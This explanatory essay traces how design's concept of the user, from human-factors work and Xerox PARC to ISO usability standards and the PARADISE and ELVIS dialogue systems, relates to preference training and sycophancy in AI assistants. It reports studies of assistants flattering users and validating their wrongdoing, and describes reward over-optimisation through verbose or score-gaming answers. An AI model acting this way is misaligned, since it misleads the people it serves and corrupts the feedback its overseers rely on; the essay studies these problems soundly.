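# How design's idea of the user shaped preference training and AI assistants

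## What are usability, preference training and sycophancy?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT learn part of their behaviour from human judgements. Developers show people several answers to the same request, record which one they prefer, and train the assistant to produce more answers like it. This is called preference training, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Design and human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers, had already worked for decades on the related questions of who a product's user is and how a designer can tell whether the product serves that person. Assistants now have a reputation for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate people even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. Judging whether the designers' idea of the user contributed to this fault requires clear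 definitions of a few terms that are easily confused.

### Preference, satisfaction and welfare

Suppose a woman tells an assistant about a quarrel with a friend and ends with "I think I did something wrong." The assistant can reply "You did what's right for you," or it can tell her that the friend had reason to be hurt and suggest an apology. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives her remark and the first reply as an example. She may well prefer that reply, but the second serves her better if the friend did have reason to be hurt.

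Her stated preference is what she says or clicks when someone asks which reply is better. A thumbs-up also counts. Her user satisfaction is how much she reports liking the assistant, such as 6 out of 7 on a questionnaire. Her user welfare is how well her life or interests actually go, which here includes whether she keeps the friend. Clicks don't record that, and it may take weeks to show. Preference and satisfaction can also differ because a preference is a comparison, so she can pick the better of two replies and be unhappy with both.

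Cheng and colleagues tested a similar case by asking 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a model over eight turns of live chat. Some talked to a model that the researchers had made sycophantic, and the others to one that they had not. People who talked to the sycophantic model judged themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the sycophantic replies scored about 9% higher for quality.

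The experiment measured intentions and did not track which friendships survived. It also did not establish who was at fault in these private quarrels, so some participants may have been right to stand firm. Two companion experiments, with 1,605 participants, addressed the question of fault by using dilemmas in which an online community had already judged the person to be in the wrong, and the effects were larger. Ratings and trust rose while a plausible ingredient of welfare fell, so ratings and trust cannot simply stand in for welfare.

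In human-centred design, a team observes the people who will use a product, builds a prototype, tests it with them and revises it. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018) set the standard definition of usability as how far specified users can reach specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified setting. Satisfaction is one of three components, and avoidance of harm is a separate outcome. Usability therefore depends on which goal is specified. The soothing reply is effective if the woman's goal is to feel better tonight, but not if she wants to mend the friendship. A team that designs a ticket machine can write the goal down in advance, but the makers of a general assistant mostly cannot.

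### How RLHF works

The standard example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text. Such a model continues a text but does not reliably answer it. Given a question about the capital of France, it may well produce a question about the capital of Germany. So the team first hired about 40 contractors to write good answers, and trained the model to imitate them on roughly 13,000 prompts. This produced a model that behaved more or less like an assistant, which served as the starting point for RLHF.

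1. Sample answers. The model picks its words with some randomness, so the same prompt yields different answers. Ouyang and colleagues drew between four and nine for each prompt.
2. Collect comparisons. A rater, meaning a person whom the developer pays to compare or score answers, ranks them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts.
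3. Fit a reward model. This is a second model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Its job is to predict the raters' choices.
4. Optimise the assistant. The assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more probable. A penalty holds it near the starting model. No human judges the answers in this step.

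The reward model needs a rule that connects scores with choices. RLHF takes it from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard tool in the statistics of paired comparison. Give each answer a hidden strength p, greater than zero, and suppose that a judge picks A over B with probability pA/(pA + pB). Now write each strength as p = exp(r), so that the score r can take any value, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by exp(rA) gives

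P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(rA-rB)))

If two answers have equal scores, raters choose each one half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, raters choose A about 73% of the time; a gap of 2 raises this to 88%, and a gap of 3 to 95%. To fit the scores, the developers compute a loss for each recorded choice, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the answer the rater chose. The loss is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen answer higher by 1, and 1.31 if it scored that answer lower by 1. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss.

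The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change any predicted choice. The zero point is a convention, which Ouyang and colleagues set so that the contractors' own demonstrations scored 0 on average. A reward therefore indicates which answer people would probably choose, but not whether anyone was satisfied with it. The formula also combines all the raters' choices, so a gap of 1 can mean either that every rater leans mildly towards A or that 73 raters in 100 are sure of A and the other 27 are sure of B. Some disagreement of this kind is normal, and the InstructGPT raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

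The penalty in the last step has a simple form. For each answer, the assistant receives

reward - β × log(probability under the assistant / probability under the starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over answers, the logarithmic term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In a textbook on the method, Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the assistant that would do best under this rule. It gives each answer its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

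Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and A's reward is higher by 1. With β = 1, the ideal assistant gives A 73% of the time when it chooses between the two, which matches the raters' own split. With β = 0.5, the share is 88%. With β = 0.1, the assistant almost always gives A. A moderate majority among raters can thus become a near-uniform habit in the assistant, depending on β, which the raters never see. Real training runs push the assistant toward this ideal but stop short of it.

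The penalty is there because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human preferences, and an assistant trained too hard to raise its score will learn to give answers that score well for bad reasons. Lambert calls this over-optimisation and mentions verbose, confident answers that are no more helpful, as well as repeated rare words that happen to raise the score. The penalty limits how far the assistant moves from its starting point, whether the change is good or bad.

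Lambert contrasts the reward model's score with the true goal, which he describes as "actual user satisfaction". The phrase identifies satisfaction as what the score misses, but doesn't address the further gap between satisfaction and welfare. It may not reflect his full view, since elsewhere in the same chapter he writes of the needs of users and of society. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns a model to the "stated preferences" of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers. They also pointed out that the raters had not written the prompts and might misread what a user wanted.

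### What else goes into training

Developers now use more than RLHF to turn a language model into an assistant, and may always have done so. Lambert describes a longer process, called post-training, in which human comparisons are one part. Leading companies do not publish their full methods, so outsiders do not know how much each part contributes to any particular commercial assistant.

Language models now do much of the comparing that human raters used to do. In this method, called AI feedback, a model picks the better answer. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but not very biased, while AI judgements are consistent but systematically biased. He expects developers to keep using both.

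The AI judge uses written principles to assess answers. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, from 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a principle from a list, and a model also uses a principle to choose between two answers. Rubrics are a more recent, related method, and each is a checklist for a single prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a request that a museum curator might make, and its first item requires the answer to contain exactly five artefacts.

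For some tasks, a program can judge the model's answers. It compares a mathematical answer with the known result, or runs code against tests, and rewards the model accordingly. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the answer, and the method is behind much of the recent progress in reasoning. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, went through a long stage of this training, then a final stage that combined automatic checks with reward models for general preferences.

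This mixture makes it harder to blame human ratings for whatever an assistant does. But a request like the one about the quarrel with the friend has no correct answer to check replies against, so the reward has to depend on which reply a rater, a user or an AI model with a list of principles judges to be better.

### Sycophancy

People worried about flattering machines before ChatGPT. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), Cotra described sycophants in 2021 as people who do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy", and a year later Perez and colleagues noted that language models repeat a user's preferred answers. A popular definition from Sharma and colleagues describes sycophancy as responses that match a user's beliefs rather than the truth. The term became more widely known with an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025.

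Agreement on facts is the easier kind to define. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who states that 18-12 = 5 and a model that agrees, though it would otherwise have answered 6. If the user had said 6, the model's agreement would have been genuine. The test therefore needs a correct answer, and preferably also evidence of what the model answers when nobody has given an opinion. Praise is a separate behaviour that may or may not accompany the false agreement.

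Validation of conduct is harder to detect. Cheng and colleagues call it social sycophancy, in which a model affirms users' actions, perspectives and self-image. This can happen even when the model contradicts what the user says. The woman said that she had done something wrong, and the reply "You did what's right for you" flatters her by denying it. A test that looked only for agreement with her statement would not detect the sycophancy. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a framework for measuring social sycophancy, builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the image of themselves that people want to keep up in company. It counts a model as socially sycophantic when the model protects the user's face excessively.

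*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) lists four forms of sycophancy, which the quarrel can illustrate. In validation, the assistant affirms the woman's feelings or actions. In indirectness, it softens its criticism, perhaps so much that she could miss it. In framing, it proceeds as though her claim that her friend "overreacted" were settled. In moral sycophancy, it takes the side of whoever is asking, so the friend would also hear that she was right if she asked about the same quarrel.

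Judging whether agreement is excessive requires a standard, and questions about conduct have no answer key. Researchers mostly use other people's judgments instead. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members vote on who was at fault in a dispute, choosing only posts where the vote had gone against the poster. On average, the eleven AI models they tested sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The discrepancy is large, though a forum vote doesn't establish who was morally right. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge in their preprint that the human responses they used, which came from Reddit and professional advice columnists, probably reflect American norms.

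Kind words are not always sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes that affirmation becomes sycophancy when it displaces independent judgement or a correction that was due; warmth, politeness and honest agreement do not qualify on their own. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) similarly distinguishes "substantive" sycophancy, where the model's judgement gives way, from "social" sycophancy, which may be appropriate depending on the situation. An assistant can tell the woman that the quarrel sounds painful and still advise her to apologise. One of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues supports this distinction. The content of the advice affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but the researchers found no significant difference between replies in a warm, human-like tone and replies in a neutral, machine-like one.

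### Resemblance, descent and cause

The idea that design led to sycophancy in AI assistants combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that designers taught the software industry to please the user, the second is that the industry built that lesson into a reward for training assistants, and the third is that this reward made assistants flatter users.

A rater who picks the better of two answers looks much like a participant in a usability study who picks the better of two screens. A careful description of both practices is enough to show the resemblance. To show that one descends from the other, we also need to identify how it passed between fields, such as through a citation, a person who changed fields, or a company that applied its old product metrics to a new model. Similar practices can also have a common ancestor. Lambert traces RLHF to the study of preferences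 in philosophy, psychology and economics, to optimal control and reinforcement learning, and to deep learning. Design does not appear in his list, which is a reason for caution but does not rule out descent.

Even if preference training inherited its idea of the user from design, that inheritance may not have caused the sycophancy. Engineers who knew nothing about design might have asked people which answer they liked, simply because that is easy to ask, and ended up with the same flattering assistant. To show that the inheritance caused the sycophancy, one would need reasons to think that a different idea of the user would have led to different training, and that this training would have made the assistant less sycophantic.

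## How did designers come to define the user?

In the 1950s a computer filled a room, and its users were trained employees of the company that owned or leased it. Taylor Majewski writes in MIT Technology Review that in the 1960s the word "user" spread to students and anyone else who worked with a computer. It stuck when people began to buy their own computers in the 1970s, even though someone who buys a car is called its owner. Designers of other equipment had meanwhile worked out detailed pictures of the person at the controls, and computer researchers borrowed from their work.

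### Human factors

Henry Dreyfuss, an American industrial designer whose office worked on Bell's telephones and John Deere's tractors, named his users Joe and Josephine in *Designing for People* (1955). They were a man and a woman whom his staff had drawn from tables of body measurements. A designer could check a seat or a handset against the drawings before anyone built it. Dreyfuss thought a design had succeeded if contact with it made people safer, more comfortable, more efficient, happier or "more eager to purchase", and he did not rank these aims.

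Human factors, the study of people's abilities and limits in order to design equipment, grew quickly during the Second World War. Pilots of B-17 bombers kept retracting the wheels after landing when they meant to retract the flaps. The resulting crashes counted as pilot error until the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two controls looked alike and sat close together. He proposed knobs of different shapes.

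Kushner (2020), in *The Instrumentalised User*, finds the same attitude in Edward Llewellyn-Thomas, a Toronto doctor and engineer who complained in 1965 that engineers had "a weakness for designing as though they could change men". Llewellyn-Thomas wanted machines to suit the human body and its natural capabilities. He also described the human as one element of a system, alongside the gun or the sewing machine, all serving a common end. Kushner objects that somebody outside the system picks that end. For example, a cockpit can suit the pilot's hands and eyes even when the mission is bad for the pilot.

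### Secretaries and managers at Xerox PARC

The engineers who built the first interactive computers, in military-funded laboratories in the 1960s, designed for people like themselves. *Machinery for managers* (Schirvar, 2023), a history of early human-computer interaction, describes how the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider timed his own working day. He found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, and he wanted computers to take over that clerical part. Douglas Engelbart, co-inventor of the mouse, designed for "knowledge workers" who would willingly spend time learning a complicated system.

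Xerox, which made office copiers, founded its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970 and hired many of Engelbart's staff. Xerox hoped to sell computers to ordinary offices. Bill English, one of those hired, recalled that the team now had to think about the "naïve user", and that the nontechnical people around them were secretaries. In 1973 the computer scientist Larry Tesler ran two studies of text editing with a PARC secretary, Sylvia Adams. He watched her use a prototype and asked her what she thought of it.

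A more ambitious project began the next year under Allen Newell, a pioneer of both AI and cognitive psychology, with his doctoral students Stuart Card and Thomas Moran. They wanted a model of the user that designers could consult instead of running trials with people. They filmed colleagues editing a manuscript, asked them to think aloud, and broke the recordings into operations such as "look-at" and "choose", each lasting half a second to five seconds. Card drew on industrial engineers who had divided factory work into elementary motions. Moran disliked this approach and wrote in 1975 that the group had to choose between "being psychologists or being time-study hacks".

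The group's first major report, in 1976, rested on one main experiment with one person. Subject 13 was a highly skilled secretary who edited a manuscript for about twenty minutes. Card, Moran and Newell wrote "she" for Subject 13 and "he" for the user she represented. When they submitted the work to a journal, a referee pointed out that she typed 103 words per minute, which was hardly typical even of secretaries. The version published in 1980 added computer scientists as subjects, and its title changed from "manuscript editing" to "computer text editing".

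By 1983, when the three published *The Psychology of Human-Computer Interaction*, the secretary had become the exception. The book contained a method for predicting how long a task would take, called the keystroke-level model, in which a designer adds up standard times for small actions. Mental preparation takes 1.35 seconds, moving a hand between keyboard and mouse 0.40, and pointing at something 1.10. A key or button press takes 0.28 seconds for a person whom the book calls the "average non-secretary typist". Suppose a manager replaces a five-letter word. He thinks, reaches for the mouse, points, clicks, returns to the keyboard and types, which comes to

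1.35 + 0.40 + 1.10 + 0.40 + (6 × 0.28) = 4.93 seconds

At Subject 13's typing speed, the same edit would take just under 4 seconds, so the prediction depends on which user the designer has in mind. It also assumes that the manager knows which word he wants and makes no mistakes. It doesn't account for whether he likes the editor or needed to write the letter at all.

Schirvar attributes the change of user to the market. Xerox's machines had become too expensive for an executive to justify buying one for his secretary, and companies were moving typing to middle managers to save on labour. Manufacturers therefore had to persuade managers that a keyboard was a tool for thinking. The group's memos and successive drafts fit this account well. But the referee's comment gives a second reason, because one very fast typist was a poor sample regardless of what Xerox hoped to sell.

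In 1981 three computer scientists accused Moran of treating human behaviour as secondary to the computer system's performance, regardless of what people wanted to achieve with the system. Moran replied that a powerful psychology of the user "could be used against, as well as for, the user".

### User-centred design and user experience

Donald Norman and Stephen Draper gave the new approach its name in *User Centered System Design* (1986), a collection of essays they edited. Norman, a cognitive scientist, argued in his chapter that the needs of users should dominate the design of the interface, and that the needs of the interface should dominate the design of everything behind it. Programmers commonly built the functions first instead, and added a screen at the end.

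Norman's example of bad design was a bath with separate hot and cold taps. The bather cares about the temperature and the amount of water, but each tap affects both. Norman used the term "gulf of execution" for the distance between what people intend and the actions a device allows. The "gulf of evaluation" is the distance between the state of the device and what people can understand of it, as when the bather can't tell whether the water is getting warmer. He divided an action into seven stages: forming a goal, forming an intention, specifying the action, carrying it out, perceiving the result, interpreting it, and comparing it with the goal. He offered the stages as an approximation and didn't claim that people always go through them in order.

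Other researchers wanted designers to consider more about the person. Kushner cites a 1984 review in which Ben Shneiderman complained that Card, Moran and Newell had ignored differences in gender, culture and motivation among users. Liam Bannon, a contributor to Norman and Draper's book, wrote in 1991 that people have "values, goals, and beliefs about life and work" and that designers should treat them as actors, not as components, as the field of human factors had done.

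"User experience" became a common term in the 1990s. Majewski reports that Norman joined Apple early in the decade as "user experience architect" and was the first person to have the phrase in a job title. The term covers feelings and expectations as well as performance. Companies had good reason to care about users' feelings and expectations, because a customer at home could stop using a product that annoyed her, unlike a secretary who had to use whatever her employer installed.

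Majewski also argues that the vagueness of "user" made it easier for companies to treat people as numbers and to adopt dark patterns. These are interface features that push people towards a choice, such as an "Agree" button larger than "Disagree". The examples are real, but they don't show that the word caused these practices. Facebook switched to "people" around 2014, and its parent company still counts monthly active users. By 2008 Norman himself had turned against the word, calling it derogatory and asking designers to say "people".

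### How ISO measures usability

Part 11 of *Ergonomic requirements for office work with visual display terminals (VDTs)* (1998), published by the international standards body ISO, gave usability its standard definition. It defines usability in terms of the effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction with which specified users achieve specified goals in a specified context. The context includes the tasks, the equipment and the physical and social surroundings, including the lighting and how the office is organised.

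Effectiveness means how accurately and completely people achieve the goal. In ISO's example, people copy a two-page document, and an evaluator can count spelling mistakes and divide the number of words copied by the number in the original. Efficiency relates that result to the time, effort or money it took. Satisfaction meant freedom from discomfort and a positive attitude to the product. An evaluator could measure it with rating scales or by counting the favourable and unfavourable remarks people made as they worked.

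The measures can rank products differently. If a typist copies all 500 words of a document in 10 minutes with one editor and 450 words in 6 minutes with another, the first editor is more effective because she completes 100% of the document instead of 90%. The second is more efficient because she completes 15% of the document per minute instead of 10%. She may like either one better, and researchers have since studied how often preference and performance differ. ISO asked for at least one measure of each component but gave no general rule for combining them, because the importance of each component depends on the purpose.

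ISO's definition refers to specified users, goals and contexts, because a product that suits one person may not suit another. A text editor that works well for a trained typist, for example, may be too difficult for a headteacher. An evaluator therefore has to write down who the people are, what they are trying to do and where. For a general-purpose product, ISO recommended measuring usability in several representative contexts, while recognising that these would cover only some of the possible uses. It warned that short measurement periods can miss rare but serious events. It also listed some slower signs of satisfaction, including absenteeism, reports of health problems and how often people ask to move to another job, which reflect user welfare much more closely than a rating does.

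ISO revised the standard in 2018.

| | 1998 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What people use | Products, mainly in office work | Systems, products and services |
| Goals | Intended outcomes, with examples from office work | A wider range, explicitly including personal and organisational outcomes |
| Efficiency | Resources set against accuracy and completeness | Resources set against the results achieved |
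| Satisfaction | Freedom from discomfort, and positive attitudes | How far people's physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations |
| Harm from use | Not a defined term | A defined outcome, separate from usability |

In its 1998 text, ISO addressed harm only indirectly, saying that designing for usability would help reduce adverse effects on health and safety. It left the rest of ergonomics to another standard. In 2018 it defined harm from use as negative consequences for health, safety, finances or the environment, whether for the user or any other stakeholder. It grouped avoidance of harm with usability, accessibility and user experience under a broader heading, "human-centred quality". A product can therefore score well on usability and still do harm, so reporting only usability leaves the assessment incomplete.

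The definition of harm also has gaps. It covers only health, safety, money and the environment. The woman who asks an assistant about her quarrel could lose a friend because of the advice, but that would count as harm only if it made her ill. The definition of satisfaction is more demanding now that it includes her needs, but it also includes her expectations, and a flattering reply meets those if she expects to hear that she was right.

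### Woolgar and the usability trial

An evaluator who has to specify the user can choose who that user is. The sociologist Steve Woolgar watched people do this over eighteen months at a British company that made microcomputers, mainly for schools. He describes the study in "Configuring the User", which he circulated as a draft in 1990 and published in Law's *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991). By configuring, he means defining who the future users are and setting limits on what they are likely to do.

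The company wanted novices to test a new computer and its manuals, but it turned down a plan to recruit students because it wanted secrecy. Woolgar, then working there as a project manager's assistant, volunteered to play the naive user. A colleague rebuked him, saying that nobody inside the company could see things as users did. He became a test subject anyway. The other subjects were two night-shift workers from the factory, the head of the department running the trials, a technical writer and a psychologist on a temporary post.

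The trials took place in the sitting room of a terraced house, with coffee and a television to make it feel ordinary. The testers wanted to watch natural behaviour, yet they kept telling people what a natural user would do. When one subject seemed unsure whether a program was on the machine, a tester told her she would know, adding "That's one reason you'd buy it!" In another session, a woman named Ruth tried to connect a printer, couldn't find where the plug went, and said she must be "extremely thick". The testers eventually realised that the cable they had given her was for an older model and could not fit.

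Woolgar concludes that the trials helped define the user, although the company thought it was checking the machine against existing users. The limits on users continued after the sale, with labels warning that opening the case would void the warranty. Some engineers saw little point in asking users what they wanted, since users knew only what was already on the market and the company knew what was coming.

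Woolgar's evidence comes from one company and six test subjects. Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams use the study as a leading example of why science and technology researchers should pay more attention to method, though they acknowledge that others took up his idea widely. *Reconfiguring the user*, a study of a software method in which users take part throughout development, found that users and the designers' own organisations also configure designers. Woolgar's material contains small cases of this, such as when a technical writer redrew a diagram for the manual's next draft because a subject had misunderstood it.

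Somebody has to choose the people and the tasks for any test, so even a better laboratory could not avoid configuring the user. The practical danger is that the company forgets it made that choice and assumes teachers behave the way six colleagues did.

### Who disappears behind "the user"

Baumer and Brubaker (2017), in *Post-Userism*, extend the criticism from particular trials to the whole field. They divide HCI into three waves. In the first, researchers studied a person exchanging information with a machine, as at PARC. In the second, they studied people at work in organisations, and in the third, they studied leisure, family life and culture as well. Each wave broadened the research, but in all three, designers took account of people only once they became users. On a social network, for instance, someone tagged in another person's photograph may have to open an account to remove the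 tag.

They describe five situations in which the idea of the user breaks down:

- Indirection: one person operates the system for another. In slums in Bangalore, people who cannot read rely on neighbours or relatives to do it.
- Transience: someone returns repeatedly, but the system keeps no lasting record of them, as with throwaway accounts on Reddit.
- Multiplicity: one person keeps several accounts, perhaps to separate work from private life.
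- Absence: a system affects someone who never touches it. Searches for typically African American names brought up more advertisements suggesting an arrest record, which an employer might see.
- Hybridity: people deal with a mixture of humans and machines, such as a digital assistant that passes hard requests to staff.

Absence matters most for the quarrel, because the woman's friend never opens the assistant or rates an answer, yet the advice may determine whether the friend gets an apology. ISO's 2018 wording covers her as a stakeholder, so the profession had a name for people in her position. Baumer and Brubaker complain that designers had few ways to represent such people in an actual design, and they offer their list as a way of framing problems rather than solving them.

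They also give the main defence of the concept, which is that "the user" gave designers a vocabulary for the human side of computing and let them build human needs into a product. The history supports this. Licklider and Engelbart designed for people like themselves, and the engineers who came to PARC watched a secretary work only because they had the idea of a naïve user. At the company Woolgar studied, a member of the support staff cited "your average teacher" in objecting to engineers who had expected customers to set up a machine by typing a long line of meaningless characters.

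The people who spoke for users in that company gained influence by doing so. Kushner cites Geoff Cooper and John Bowers, who argue similarly that HCI as a whole justifies its existence by claiming to know what users need. Researchers therefore have a stake in the concept of the user, but the teacher's difficulty was still real. Talking about the user was better than ignoring everyone outside the engineering department, although it usually left the decisions with the company. Participatory design aimed to change who made those decisions.

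### Assumptions that later designers inherited

In the 2010s, people evaluating software could use an existing setup in which one person sits at one interface. Researchers had studied groups and organisations since the 1980s, but a single user was easier to recruit, film and score. In that setup, the quarrel involves a woman and an assistant, and the friend is part of the background.

Designers also assume that the user starts with a goal. Norman's stages begin with one, the keystroke-level model assumes one, and the tester supplies one in a usability trial. This works well for connecting a printer. But the woman may not know whether she wants comfort, a verdict or her friend back, and the assistant's reply can affect which of these she ends up wanting.

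Finally, designers judged success soon after use. Subject 13 edited for twenty minutes, and Woolgar's testers discussed each trial as soon as it ended. ISO had suggested evidence that takes longer to appear, such as absenteeism and transfer requests, but employers collect those records about their staff. A company that sells software to the public has no such records about its customers, though it can ask them for a rating before they leave the screen.

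## When did user satisfaction become a training reward?

A telephone company has the same difficulty, because its logs record how long a call lasted but not whether it helped the caller. In the 1990s, AT&T researchers building automated phone services therefore surveyed their test callers right after each call. By 2000, one of them, Marilyn Walker, had fitted a formula to the survey answers and used it as the reward for training a system that talked to people, 22 years before ChatGPT appeared.

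### PARADISE

Spoken dialogue systems hold simple conversations about things like train times, and it was hard to say which of two such systems was better. *PARADISE*, a 1997 paper by Walker, Litman and colleagues, illustrates the problem with two Italian timetable systems. A caller asks to travel from Torino to Milano, and both systems mishear the first city. One asks her to confirm, yes or no, that she wants to go from Trento to Milano. The other asks what time she wants to leave Merano, without checking the city first, and she has to correct it. An earlier study had found that the first system completed more requests but that its conversations were about twice as long, and nobody could say which difference mattered more.

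PARADISE lets the callers' satisfaction decide:

1. Give people tasks, such as finding an evening train to Milano, and have them call the system.
2. Survey them afterwards and turn the answers into a satisfaction score.
3. Measure how far each call succeeded at the task, and what it cost in time, utterances or corrections.
4. Use linear regression to find the weights on success and costs that best predict the satisfaction scores.

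The result is a formula of the form

performance = a × success - (w₁ × cost₁ + w₂ × cost₂ + ...)

in which each measure is first converted into standard deviations from its mean, so that seconds and error counts share a scale. Once the researchers have the weights, they can stop surveying people and predict satisfaction from the other measures. Walker and colleagues recommended this as a saving, though they also warned against applying a formula from one system to another without further tests.

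They illustrated the method with invented data for 16 callers. The first system conveyed information more accurately, with an average success score of 0.83 against 0.66, but its calls averaged 27 utterances of correction against about 10. Regression gave success a weight of .40 and corrections a weight of .78. The first system scored -0.44 for performance and the second +0.44, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The example isn't evidence of what callers want, since the data were invented, but it shows that the less accurate system can score higher under this method, because accuracy counts only to the extent that it predicts satisfaction.

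Walker and colleagues used user satisfaction as the indicator of usability, and treated effectiveness and efficiency as predictors of satisfaction. ISO's definition of usability, published a year later, instead has three components: effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction.

### Training ELVIS

In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (2000), Walker moved from evaluating systems to training one. ELVIS, the Email Voice Interactive System, read people their email over the phone. Its lines were scripted, and it had to learn which script to use. It could lead the caller through one question at a time or wait for her to say what she wanted. It also had three ways to summarise a folder and three ways to present several matching messages.

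Walker recruited 73 people, who each made three calls while ELVIS chose among its scripts at random. This produced 219 training dialogues. In one task, the caller had to find a message from Kim and note the time and place of a meeting. After each call, callers entered what they had found in a web form, said whether they had completed the task, and answered survey questions, such as whether ELVIS had understood them, whether the pace was right, and whether they would use it regularly. The answers added up to a satisfaction score between 8 and 40.

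Walker modelled the survey on earlier studies of telephone services, including one on their "usability attributes". She and her colleagues also presented ELVIS at CHI, the main HCI conference, in 1998. In dialogue research, at least, we can trace how usability testing fed into a training reward.

She had considered simpler rewards and rejected them. The effort a call takes depends on the system and the task, so a raw count of minutes or turns says little. Making callers confirm every utterance annoys them without necessarily helping more of them finish. Satisfaction alone would not do either, because a system is not successful "unless it helps the user complete a task". She therefore wanted a reward that combined these measures, and used PARADISE to find the weights:

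Performance = .27 × Comp + .54 × MRS - .09 × BargeIn% + .15 × Rejection%

Comp records whether the caller said she had completed the task. MRS is the mean recognition score, which measures how accurately ELVIS recognized her speech. BargeIn% reflects how often she interrupted, and Rejection% reflects how often ELVIS told her that it had not understood. Rejection% surprisingly has a plus sign, perhaps because callers would rather repeat themselves than have a system act on a mistake. The formula accounted for 39% of the variance in satisfaction. It did about as well on calls that Walker had not used to fit it, so the pattern was stable, but most of the variation had other sources.

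Training worked backwards from the end of each call. The formula gave a reward for the final state, and no earlier step earned a reward of its own. The value of using a script at some earlier point was then

value(script, state) = sum over next states of [probability of next state × value of the best script there]

with the probabilities estimated from the recorded calls. Repeating this calculation until the values settled showed which script was worth most in each state. ELVIS learned to lead the caller with questions and to read out the first matching message without waiting for her to choose. Walker then tried the trained version on six new people, who made 18 calls.

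| Average per call | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (8 to 40) | 27.5 | 31.7 |
| Callers reporting the task done | 85% | 94% |
| Length of call, in seconds | 312 | 369 |
| Caller's turns | 20.0 | 25.8 |
| Interruptions by the caller | 3.7 | 7.8 |

Satisfaction rose by about four points and calls became almost a minute longer. Length does not appear in the formula, so nothing in the training discouraged long calls. The longer calls may still have been worthwhile for callers. In the training calls, too, people were more satisfied when ELVIS led the conversation, even though those calls took longer, and ELVIS understood them much better. The test is weak evidence, since it had only six participants and the result barely reached significance (p = .047). Interruptions doubled even though the formula penalises them, perhaps because callers were cutting short messages they had not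 asked to hear.

### The wrong meeting time

Walker used callers' own judgment of whether they had succeeded, although she could have checked this from what they wrote on the form. Earlier results had suggested that perceived success predicted satisfaction better than actual success did.

Comp is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and its mean in training was .85, so its standard deviation was √(.85 × .15), or about .357. Going from no to yes therefore raised Comp by 1/.357 = 2.8 standard deviations, which, multiplied by the weight of .27, added 0.76 to the reward. ELVIS would have had to raise its speech recognition score by 1.4 standard deviations to gain as much.

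Suppose Kim's message puts the meeting at 10:00, but the caller writes down 10:30 and reports that she has completed the task. The call receives the full 0.76 for task success, and she arrives half an hour late. If she had written 10:00 but doubted that she had the right message, the reward would have been 0.76 lower. Walker had added task success to the reward because satisfaction could not guarantee it, but she measured success by whether callers believed they had completed the task. The 94% in the test also measures callers' belief.

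Basing the reward on satisfaction had a practical advantage. Walker pointed out that callers could complete the tasks with any combination of scripts, so a reward for completion alone would not have distinguished between them. The formula let her choose among versions that all worked. This is sensible when the versions serve people equally well, but it becomes risky when they don't.

She also noted that her callers were beginners, whose preferences might change with experience. A follow-up study in 2000 tested this on three phone systems. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) summarises the results. A formula fitted to beginners explained 47% of the variance in their satisfaction, but only 4% when the researchers applied it to experienced users of one of the systems. The beginners who took the survey had in effect become the specified user,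 and the formula was of almost no use for more experienced users.

### How far the likeness to a reward model goes

A PARADISE formula, like the reward model in RLHF, predicts human judgements and then replaces them during training. Both can go wrong by rewarding whatever happened to accompany approval in the data.

An ELVIS caller scored a whole conversation she had just had, while an InstructGPT rater ranked answers, usually to somebody else's prompt. The caller was closer to a real user, although she was looking for Kim's message only because Walker had asked her to. Dialogue researchers also considered using outside judges. Deriu and colleagues describe a study in which experts' ratings of conversations correlated with users' own at 0.66. Experts were easier to recruit for live services than callers, who seldom want to press a button after every exchange.

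The inputs differ too. Walker's formula has four terms, and readers can see that speech recognition counts twice as much as perceived success. A reward model's score can depend on anything in the text, including tone, detail or flattery, and its millions or billions of parameters are much harder to inspect.

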